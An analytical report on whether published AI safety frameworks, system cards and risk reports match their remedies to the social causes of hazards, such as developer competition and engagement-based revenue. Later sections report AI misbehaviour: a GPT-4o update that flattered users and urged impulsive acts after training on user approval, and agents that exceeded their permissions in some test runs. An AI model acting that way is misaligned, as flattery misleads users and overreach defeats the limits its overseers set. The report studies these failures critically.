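# AI risk assessments that diagnose social failures and prescribe technical remedies

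## What does it mean for a remedy to miss the cause of a hazard?

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish documents about how those systems could do harm and what the company will do to prevent it. Governments publish similar ones. Each document deals with hazards, meaning conditions or events that can lead to harm, such as a chatbot helping someone make a weapon or an AI agent breaking into another firm's computers. The documents usually also list causal factors, which make a hazard more likely or its harm worse. Some of these factors are in the software. Others are social, such as developers racing one another to release, products earning more when people can't put them down, or a government using a system against its own citizens. The documents then propose remedies, which they mostly call "mitigations". Sometimes a remedy changes only the software although the cause is social.

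A remedy misses the cause of a hazard if it leaves that cause as strong as before. A filter can block a dangerous answer without reducing the commercial pressure that led a company to release the product too early.

### Three kinds of document

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that links dangerous model abilities to the safeguards they call for. The developer writes it partly for its own staff, who have to follow it, and partly for regulators, customers and critics. Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. California requires the largest developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Its Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA, a public archive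 of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million and a model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's version of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the framework requirement in Illinois starts a year later, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

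A system card is the report a developer publishes with a particular model. It describes the tests the developer ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Customers, outside researchers, journalists and regulators read it. California requires a "transparency report" before or at the release of each new frontier model. In it, the largest developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information satisfies the law.

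A risk report periodically assesses how dangerous AI systems are and whether the safeguards are adequate, rather than evaluating a single launch. Companies write such reports for their boards, for regulators and sometimes for the public. California requires a narrow version, in which the largest developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and the public-records law doesn't cover the summaries. Governments also commission risk reports, the best known of which is the International AI Safety Report, written for policymakers by a panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. No statute requires that report.

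European law regulates the safety work more than any of these documents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to comply. Its signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards before the model goes on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta did not, Tech Policy Press reported. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand changes from providers and fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Britain has no comparable law. The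 Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in 2024, but the government has so far relied on summits and a testing institute, according to *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Rough, 2026).

These laws push developers to have remedies and to do what they promised, but they do much less to ensure that the remedies address the causes. California defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" and lists ten topics it must cover, from capability thresholds to internal governance. None of the ten concerns how the developer earns its money or what its rivals are doing. Illinois, unlike the other two states, also requires a yearly outside audit, but the auditors will check each company against the company's own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. A developer could presumably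 pass with a framework that names a social cause and does nothing about it.

### From hazard to remedy

In most frameworks, the developer chooses remedies in the same way. It picks a hazard and writes a threat model, which METR describes as one of the "plausible pathways through which frontier systems may result in catastrophic harm". For biological weapons, the path might run from a person with bad intentions and a little training, through advice from a model, to a working weapon. The developer then asks which capabilities a model would need for someone to follow that path. Google DeepMind, for example, looks for the minimal set. Those capabilities define a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR surveyed, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds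 make and use such weapons. The developer tests each model and, if it crosses the threshold, restricts what users can get from it and protects its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft.

Where a framework starts its analysis strongly affects which remedies it prescribes. The three most common threat models METR found were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. All three start with something a model can do. A developer's decision to release a model in a given week because a competitor was about to release one comes before that starting point, so it never gets a threshold. The frameworks do cover some of the developer's conduct, though. All twelve included some form of accountability, such as oversight by a board or an outside party, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment.

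Remedies can be classed by what they change. A technical remedy changes a model or the software and hardware around it, as when developers retrain the model, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor it or run it on isolated machines. An organizational remedy changes how one organization decides, staffs, checks or escalates. One part of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for developers, covers who answers for which risk, what resources they get and how to promote a healthy risk culture. An institutional remedy changes the laws, liabilities, contracts, markets or outside checks that bind organizations. The European fines and the Illinois audit are both institutional remedies. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit, for which large developers must hire an independent firm each year from 2028.

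Some measures are hard to assign to a single class. A monitoring program, for example, may detect a suspicious conversation. If the program ends the conversation automatically, the remedy is technical. If it sends an alert to a queue, the remedy is also organizational, because somebody has to be on shift, read the alert and have the authority to act. It seems best to count this second case as two remedies, because one can fail while the other works, as when the program raises an alert that nobody reads. An audit is an organizational remedy if the company invites the auditor and can send them away, and an institutional one if a statute requires it.

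Whether a remedy is technical or social also doesn't determine which cause it acts on. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collected 831 measures from 13 documents and considered sorting them by whether "the intervention or target" was a technical system or human behavior. But a technical intervention can have a human target. A pop-up that tells a user to take a break is software meant to change what a person does. A tamper-proof log is also software, and it can help a regulator hold a company's management to account.

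### Where a cause sits

A model from safety research in older industries helps locate the causes of a hazard. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997), which draws on decades of work at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, describes safety as a stack of layers. The hazardous work and its equipment are at the bottom. Above them are the staff who do the work, the managers who plan it, the company, regulators and industry associations, and finally the government. Higher layers control lower ones through laws, regulations, company policy and plans, and learn what is actually happening from logs, incident reports and reviews. Fast technological change, market shifts and swings in public opinion also put pressure on the layers from outside.

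One of Rasmussen's cases is a truck that went off the road and spilled oil into a drinking-water supply. He placed the ruptured tank and excessive speed at the level of equipment and driving. He placed the haulage company's schedules, the competition behind them, the road maintenance budget, and the national rules on tank design at higher levels. A stronger tank might have prevented the spill, but it would not have changed the schedules.

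Even if the tank holds, the schedules still matter because, Rasmussen argued, defenses wear away. In his account, managers push for lower cost and staff look for less effort, so everyday practice drifts toward the limits of safety. When a system has several backup defenses, losing one has no visible effect, and nobody notices the drift until an ordinary slip sets off an accident. He interpreted the court reports on Bhopal, Chernobyl and the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge this way, and argued that if an extra safety measure had prevented that particular slip, another would very likely have set off the accident later. Because this interpretation starts from disasters that happened, we can't use it to tell how many firms faced the same pressure without one. But it gives us reason to think that a cause left in place can undo a remedy applied further along the causal chain.

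The layers carry over to AI fairly easily. The model, its filters and its servers are the equipment. Engineers, testers and the people who read alerts are the staff, and the people who set launch dates are the management. Pricing and growth targets belong to the company layer, and the AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services belong to the regulator layer. Technical remedies therefore act on the bottom layer, organizational ones on the middle layers, and institutional ones mostly on the regulators and the layers above them. Competition between developers is harder to place, since it belongs to no single company. Rasmussen treated market conditions as an outside pressure on the company, and a body that can bind all the competitors has to sit above them. If the competitors are countries, even the government layer is too low. *Taking a mixed-methods approach to collision investigation*,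 which maps the causes of a crash at a railway crossing in Bangladesh, adds a top layer of international committees, and AI would need a similar layer.

### Testing a document for a mismatch

Anyone can check a document against this picture in three steps:

1. List the causal factors its writers name.
2. List the remedies they propose.
3. Draw a line from each remedy to the factor it acts on.

A mismatch is a named factor that no line reaches, in a document that presents the hazard as addressed.

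The idea has a precedent in *Designing System Reforms* (2016), for which Goode, Read and colleagues worked with people who run outdoor activities in Australia, such as canyoning and sea kayaking. They mapped the causes of a year's injuries onto Rasmussen's layers, then had the practitioners add their proposed remedies to the same layers. They set a demanding standard, requiring each set of remedies to involve at least three actors and three layers, and they prompted the practitioners with questions about financial pressure. Every set of remedies followed the basic principles of the approach, yet most did nothing about the gradual drift of working practice. The study covered only one sector and a handful of workshops, but it suggests that people find drift hard to design against even when they have just been asked about it. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute gives AI policymakers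 related advice to begin by mapping the technical and organizational parts behind a harm. The essay belongs to a wider "sociotechnical" criticism of AI safety, whose proponents locate harm in a system's use and surroundings as well as in the model.

The third step takes the most judgment. Many of the measures that the MIT AI Risk Initiative collected came with no statement of which risk they were meant to address, so the reader often has to infer the link. A workable rule is to assume that the remedy works exactly as its designers intend, then ask whether it would weaken the causal factor.

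Consider an invented companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend. The app is free, and advertisers pay for every minute a user spends in it. The company's system card names a hazard: heavy users come to depend on the bot, and some are in crisis. It names four causes. The model tends to agree with users, even when they talk of harming themselves. The company earns more the longer they stay. Rival apps have more clinging characters and take users from anyone who tones theirs down. And many users are lonely people who face a months-long wait for counseling. The card then lists five remedies and concludes that the company has addressed the hazard. The company will:

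- retrain the model to disagree when it should
- add a filter that replaces dangerous replies with a helpline number
- send the worst conversations to a human reviewer
- show a reminder to take a break after an hour
- call on "the industry" to agree limits on features that prolong use

It adds that the supply of counseling is outside the card's scope.

| Named cause | Where it sits | Remedy that acts on it | Result |
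|---|---|---|---|
| The model agrees with users in crisis | Equipment | Retraining, filter, human reviewer | A remedy reaches it |
| The company earns by the minute | Company | None | Clear mismatch |
| Rivals win users with clinging characters | Market, above the company | Appeal to "the industry" | Passed to an actor with no name and no obligation |
| Users can't get counseling | Government | None | Openly out of scope |

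The break reminder acts on long sessions, which are a result of the company's incentive, so it doesn't belong in the second row, although it looks as if it does. If every user logged off after an hour, the company would still earn by the minute, and it would have a new reason to make the reminder small and easy to dismiss. To change the incentive, the company could stop tying managers' bonuses to minutes, or charge a flat monthly fee. The fee would only weaken the incentive, though, because people who use an app a lot are less likely to cancel.

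The appeal to the industry is less clear-cut. One company can't make its rivals change their characters, so the remedy may lie with somebody else. But "the industry" is not a specific body, and nobody in it is obliged to respond. If the card had named a regulator with the power to set limits for every app, a reader could check whether the regulator was using that power. As it is, the cause may or may not ever be addressed, and the card doesn't contain enough evidence to call this a mismatch.

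An openly stated exclusion doesn't count as a mismatch either, because it misleads nobody about what the document covers. But stating an exclusion doesn't protect people from the harms it leaves out, and exclusions can be large. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the California, New York and Illinois laws all exclude lawful activity of the federal government from their definition of catastrophic risk. A developer can therefore comply with all three without planning for lawful federal uses of its models that do great harm.

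The test works only on causes that an assessment names. A rival chatbot company that never mentioned its advertising would have fewer mismatches in its table than the one above. In that sense, a mismatch counts against a relatively frank document, and the absence of one is weak evidence that the remedies address the causes.

The technical remedies in the other rows can still be useful when one row is empty. The chatbot's filter might well save lives whatever the company charged for. If the social causes can harm users only through the model's replies, a good enough filter on those replies protects users whether the company is greedy or merely careless. People have long argued about such technological fixes, and many have worked. For the chatbot, the important question is who controls the remedy once it is in place. If the managers who profit from the minutes users spend also set the reminder's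 interval, they will probably lengthen it from one hour to two after a bad quarter. The reminder could last for years, even with the incentive still there, if a regulator sets the interval and checks that the company keeps to it.

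## What do company safety frameworks commit to when competition is the danger?

A safety framework is hardest to keep to just after a model crosses a capability threshold. The developer has promised not to release the model, and sometimes not to continue training it, until stronger safeguards are ready, while rivals may be catching up. Anthropic and OpenAI have both stated how the promise changes if rivals don't wait, and neither commits to keeping it in full in that case.

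### From a threshold to a release decision

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if, for example, it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself. It counts as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The procedure then runs as follows:

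1. OpenAI runs automated tests on the model at its most capable settings, using a version that hardly ever refuses, so that the scores approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reads the results. It decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs slower and more expensive tests, such as trials by outside experts.
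3. If the model has crossed one, staff list the ways the harm could come about, match each to a safeguard, and estimate the risk that remains.
4. The group recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
5. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

A High rating holds up the release. A Critical rating holds up development itself, until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

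OpenAI applied its safety framework to a model called Astra in 2026. On August 7 it announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused work on the model, and on August 18 it said it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On September 1 it confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model, and described the stronger safeguards it would require (*Path to Astra*).

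So a threshold can stop work at a company with a product to launch, but business considerations can still enter the procedure in at least two places. The advisory group tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", and the executives who also run the business make the final decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, adds that the safeguard sections don't state how sure the company must be that a safeguard works. That vagueness leaves more room for a launch date to influence the judgment.

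### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The company dropped that form of promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

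Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026) calls the AI race a collective action problem, in which each company's sensible choice can leave everyone worse off. The total risk depends on every developer. If one company stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

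The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, points out that some of the industry recommendations used to be Anthropic's unilateral commitments.

The two lists are nearly the same for help with known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic will keep filters at least as robust as its current ones, vet users who need exemptions, and pay people who find ways around the filters. It expects to meet the industry standard continuously.

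The industry standard and Anthropic's own plan differ most for models that could automate AI research, the capability developers have most reason to race for. The standard calls for a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and for controls on insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI analyze the logs, fund unconventional security research, test its models' behavior, and publish reports with outside review. Its plan mostly lists actions rather than a level of safety to reach, and Anthropic says it can't guarantee that level alone.

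Anthropic also makes three promises that depend on its competitors:

- If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research-automation threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if it has to.
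- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy for about the same cost or less, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The list leaves out the case of a close competitor with weak safeguards. Competition of that kind led Anthropic to rewrite the policy, yet Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" a pause in such cases. Anthropic (2026) clarified in an April update that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but the update doesn't require it to.

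The first promise may already be relevant. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 securities filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met the research-automation threshold, based on what it expects from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged that this model had not met it. Since the promise covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", the filing probably satisfies the first half of the condition. The second half, clear evidence that nobody else is close, is much harder to satisfy in a tight race.

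OpenAI handles the same problem with a clause about what it calls marginal risk, the risk a company adds to what others already cause. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information that supports this claim.

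These are real constraints. Two companies with the same clause couldn't keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay above the other. But one developer with no safeguards and no such clause could still lower the minimum a lot. The test of overall risk is meant to prevent that, but because each company applies it to itself, it reproduces the collective action problem it is supposed to manage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's unprotected model makes 1,000 serious attacks possible each year, and that any other company relaxing its filters would add 20. Each of five companies could honestly call its own 2 percent increase small, but if all five relaxed their filters, they would add 100 attacks, a 10 percent increase.

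OpenAI can also take rivals into account without invoking the clause. When the advisory group decides whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient, it weighs four things, including the risk from other developers' models. The framework doesn't attach the clause's conditions to that judgment.

Anthropic has no equivalent rule requiring it to stay ahead of the worst rival, but it makes the marginal-risk argument harder to use. If it relies on that argument, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and list what it did to encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can normally approve the report themselves, but if the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints members of the board, must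 approve it too.

Google DeepMind took a related position in the February 2025 version of its framework. It recommended some safeguards to the industry collectively and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, again starts its analysis from the model, describing protocols for severe risks from "the high-impact capabilities of frontier AI models".

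In their frameworks, companies write less about commercial pressure than about competitors. Anthropic acknowledges the pressure when explaining its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety goals, writing that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It hopes that publishing the goals and grading itself against them will force the work to happen, but says they aren't hard commitments. OpenAI says it now releases better models more often than ever, which it attributes to technical advances. It responds by favoring automated tests that can keep up and doesn't discuss releasing less often.

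| Developer | Cause named | Commitment made | Layer acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developers with weak protections set the pace | Strive to promote industry-wide standards | Market and government, with no binding duty |
| Anthropic | Racing although rivals are far behind or safe | Delay until it can argue that risk is contained, or match the rivals' safety | Company |
| Anthropic | Commercial priorities crowd out safety work | Publish goals and report progress | Company |
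| OpenAI | A rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards | Lower its own safeguards only under set conditions | Equipment, with public disclosure |
| OpenAI | More frequent releases | Automate more of the testing | Equipment and staff |
| Google DeepMind (2025 version) | Other developers may not adopt similar protections | None; its own adoption may depend on theirs | None |

Anthropic's first row is hard to classify under the test for a mismatch. The company names the cause and admits it can't remove it, so it doesn't present the hazard as solved. OpenAI's fifth row is closer to a mismatch, since faster tests help a company cope with a fast release schedule and may allow an even faster one.

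### Who can stop a release

The frameworks do contain organizational remedies, which matter because a race affects safety partly through the decisions people make inside a company. Anthropic's are the more detailed. A Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant development and deployment decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, and oversees whether safety work gets enough resources. Employees can report violations anonymously, either to the officer or to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports. The company promises to protect the people who make them, and not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

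In 2026, Anthropic twice changed who can check its reasoning. In April, it gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewer. In July, it stopped sharing fully unredacted reports with all staff who have regular clearance and instead promised them to at least 200 employees, citing sensitive information and the company's growth. A third party also checks once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

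The chief executive and the officer still make the ordinary decision to go ahead, and they tell the board and the trust after approving the report. The stronger check applies only when the company relies on its rivals' conduct to justify going ahead. This seems sensible, because a chief executive in a race will find that argument especially tempting. But the company's own experts and executives decide how much the argument mattered, so the company could avoid the extra vote by emphasizing other reasons in the report.

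OpenAI employees can raise concerns about violations and ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. The group only advises. A framework can name the people who decide without guaranteeing that they have the staff to do it well, and whether OpenAI has kept enough people on this work is in dispute. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI responded that the team remains.

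Google added a governance section to its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little external accountability. The same update strengthened the technical part of the framework by raising the security standard against misuse, including measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

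The industry's shared guidance has a similar gap. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI consults when it assesses risks, left risk governance and safety culture out of its June 2025 report on mitigations. It can be reasonable to limit a report's scope, and the omission doesn't show that the Forum's members neglect either subject. But a developer that used the report as its checklist would end up with mostly technical mitigations.

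None of Anthropic's eight governance commitments deals with pay, growth targets or how the company sets launch dates. The commitments give people ways to object to a risky decision, which is very valuable, but they don't change the reasons for making one.

### Persuasion leaves one framework and enters another

The first version of OpenAI's framework had thresholds for persuasion, the danger that a model could change people's beliefs or behavior on a large scale. At the Critical level, a model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

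OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework in April 2025 and gave two reasons. It said persuasion didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also said many of the challenges of persuasion "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It also pointed to its work on C2PA, a technical standard for recording where media came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject.

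The diagnosis may well be right. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepts that persuasion needs a response from society, but objects that this doesn't excuse the developer from tracking what its model can do. The objection seems right to the extent that the two remedies address different problems. A voter can learn from a provenance label that a video is synthetic, but a label doesn't help someone being talked into a bad decision by a chatbot, since that person already knows they're talking to a machine. Without a threshold for persuasion, no test result on it can delay a release under the framework.

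The criteria for tracked categories make this outcome likely for other social harms too. A harm must be measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow loss of trust in elections, or many small manipulations that add up over years, would be unlikely to qualify, however serious it became. These criteria probably help OpenAI concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks, where a single failure could kill many people.

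Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, when Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3.0 of its framework with a wider set of risks. It added a separate capability level for manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours in identified high stakes contexts", as quoted in iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Because the wording focuses on misuse, it fits a propagandist using the model better than it fits a company whose own product earns more by being persuasive.

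OpenAI chose to drop manipulation from its voluntary Preparedness Framework, but in May 2026 it published a separate document that includes the category. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the company's practices align with California's law and the EU's code of practice. It lists harmful manipulation among four risk tiers, next to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, very likely because signatories to the EU code are asked to assess the same four risks. Manipulation's return is only partial, however, because the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for OpenAI's most serious risks.

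### What follows if one firm can't cure a race

The companies argue in their defense that a developer can't end a race by dropping out of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), accepts that commercial competition pushes safety down but argues that a successful, careful company can push it back up, because others can copy its published safety techniques and have to compete with it for staff. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, so it's hard to say how large the effect is.

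If the defense is correct, conditional promises make sense. When two developers would each prefer that both wait, but would hate to wait alone, a promise to wait if the other does could be enough, provided that each can check on the other. Anthropic's promise to match competitors that have strong safeguards works this way. But the company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition holds. And if each developer would rather rush even while the other waits, a conditional promise won't restrain either. In that case, only an outside body with power over both can help. Anthropic more or less accepts this when it says in its policy that the best way to implement its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

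The frameworks do not firmly bind the companies to work for such rules. Anthropic "will strive" to advance its recommendations, and it must account for its advocacy in a risk report only if it has used the marginal-risk argument when industry-wide risk is high. Anthropic and OpenAI propose more specific institutional remedies for the race in essays and policy papers, which commit them to much less than a framework would. Amodei lists five principles for legislation, including embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by developers together with government measures that "shift incentives".

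The defense also doesn't explain why the companies promise so little about matters they fully control. Anthropic could separate executives' bonuses from launch dates, or publish the reason whenever it brings a launch forward, whatever its rivals do. These steps would be a burden, but probably a far smaller one than sitting out a generation of models. The biological filters show that the company will keep a safeguard regardless of its rivals when it thinks the burden is bearable.

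Another gap is the company's own effect on the race. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Yet when Anthropic argues from marginal risk, the analysis it requires covers competitors' models and safeguards and the benefits of moving forward, but not how much faster rivals will move in response. A release could look harmless under that analysis and still speed up development across the field.

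The claim that competition keeps a company from acting alone looks too strong after events in late 2026. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement of AI capabilities, and other major developers backed the call (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The conditional promises don't obviously require this pause, so Anthropic seems to have chosen it alone.

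Anthropic's pause on general release is still weak evidence against the defense as a whole. The pause needn't stop training or internal use, so Anthropic may give up some revenue while keeping its technical position, and Amodei still calls a halt to development infeasible and undesirable. No one yet knows whether rivals will follow or take Anthropic's customers. The pause does suggest that the company could have promised more than it did. Unlike a voluntary pause, a promise would also bind managers in a later year if money were tighter or a rival closer.

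Anthropic may yet make a commitment that addresses competition. Its October 19 roadmap calls for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anthropic can miss this roadmap goal without breaking its safety policy.

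## How do system cards treat harms that come from product design?

A chatbot can harm people through ordinary design choices, such as how warmly it talks, what it remembers and how readily it agrees. Safety frameworks start from dangerous abilities, which these harms don't require. System cards seem better suited to dealing with these choices because they describe something people are about to use, but they mostly describe the model, and product design also includes the app and the business behind it.

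### What a system card measures

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports whether the model gives dangerous answers, whether attackers can trick it into giving them, and whether instructions hidden in an email or web page can hijack it. The card also covers health advice, factual errors, deception, disobedience and the capability thresholds of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

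In most tests of the model's answers, OpenAI collects difficult prompts, checks the model's responses against its policies, and reports the share that pass next to the previous model's share. Many of the prompts come from real conversations that earlier models handled badly, so the failure rates are much higher than in everyday use. OpenAI also runs the main safety tests without the surrounding filters, to check the model's "underlying behavior". The scores are therefore useful for comparing two models, but not for estimating how many people a product harms.

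This focus on the model goes back to the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a short document to accompany a trained model. It would state what the model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. That made sense when one team trained a model and others built products with it, because the first team couldn't know what the products would be like. But OpenAI trains the model, builds the app and sets the prices. Its system cards cover some of the software around the model, but they still mainly assess the model.

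A system card can examine a product feature that changes what the model does. OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about Dots, its always-on agents, because they work for long periods without supervision. In one test, a Dot handled a series of tasks whose permissions kept changing. It moderately overstepped its permissions in 8.6 percent of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7 percent of runs with ten. Growth targets and subscription prices produce no responses to grade, so this method can detect them only through their effects on the model.

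### The update that flattered people

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explains how this happened.

The explanation begins with reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and the training software makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover matters such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal,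 which had been limiting sycophancy.

A thumbs-up could mislead because it records how an answer felt at the time, before the user knows what came of it. Someone who asks at midnight whether to quit their job, for example, may well approve of an enthusiastic yes.

OpenAI's tests before launch had a similar weakness. In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage patterns with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, so a test that also relied partly on approval was unlikely to catch a model that had become too good at winning it. Other automated tests looked fine too, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update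 because of the positive signals from users.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version of the model. OpenAI promised better training, new system prompts and more guardrails in its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The longer account added changes to how the company decides on a launch.

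| What OpenAI said went wrong | What it promised | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| New signals weakened the main reward signal | Change training and system prompts to steer away from sycophancy | Technical |
| No required launch test measured sycophancy | Add sycophancy tests to the launch process | Organizational |
| Good results with users outweighed testers' doubts | Let behavior problems block a launch, even if A/B tests look good | Organizational |
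| OpenAI expected a subtle change and didn't announce it | Announce updates and explain their known limitations | Organizational |

The document passes the test for a mismatch because every cause in the table has a remedy that acts on it. The third row matters most. Retraining would have fixed this flaw, but another flaw that users enjoyed could have passed the same tests and reached the public. The promise to block launches addresses the decision to launch, although OpenAI doesn't name anyone with the authority to block one.

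In its account, OpenAI doesn't explore why users' approval carried so much weight. The reason may be innocent, since a company should generally give people what they like, or commercial, since people who like a chatbot come back to it. OpenAI wrote that it builds its models "for our users" but didn't discuss whether its own interest in keeping them had influenced the decision. That interest can't qualify as a mismatch under the test because OpenAI never named it as a cause.

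OpenAI wrote at the time that it described its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches". It had considered this update small, so even a system card with a good section on sycophancy would probably not have covered it. OpenAI's promise to publish limitations with smaller updates partly fills that gap.

### Emotional reliance and people in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that the estimates may change a lot because such conversations are rare and hard to detect. Still, with the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported that spring, 0.15 percent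 would be 750,000 people.

These are estimates of how many users are in trouble, not how many ChatGPT has harmed. Any service with that many users will have some who are suicidal, but the company can control how its product responds to them.

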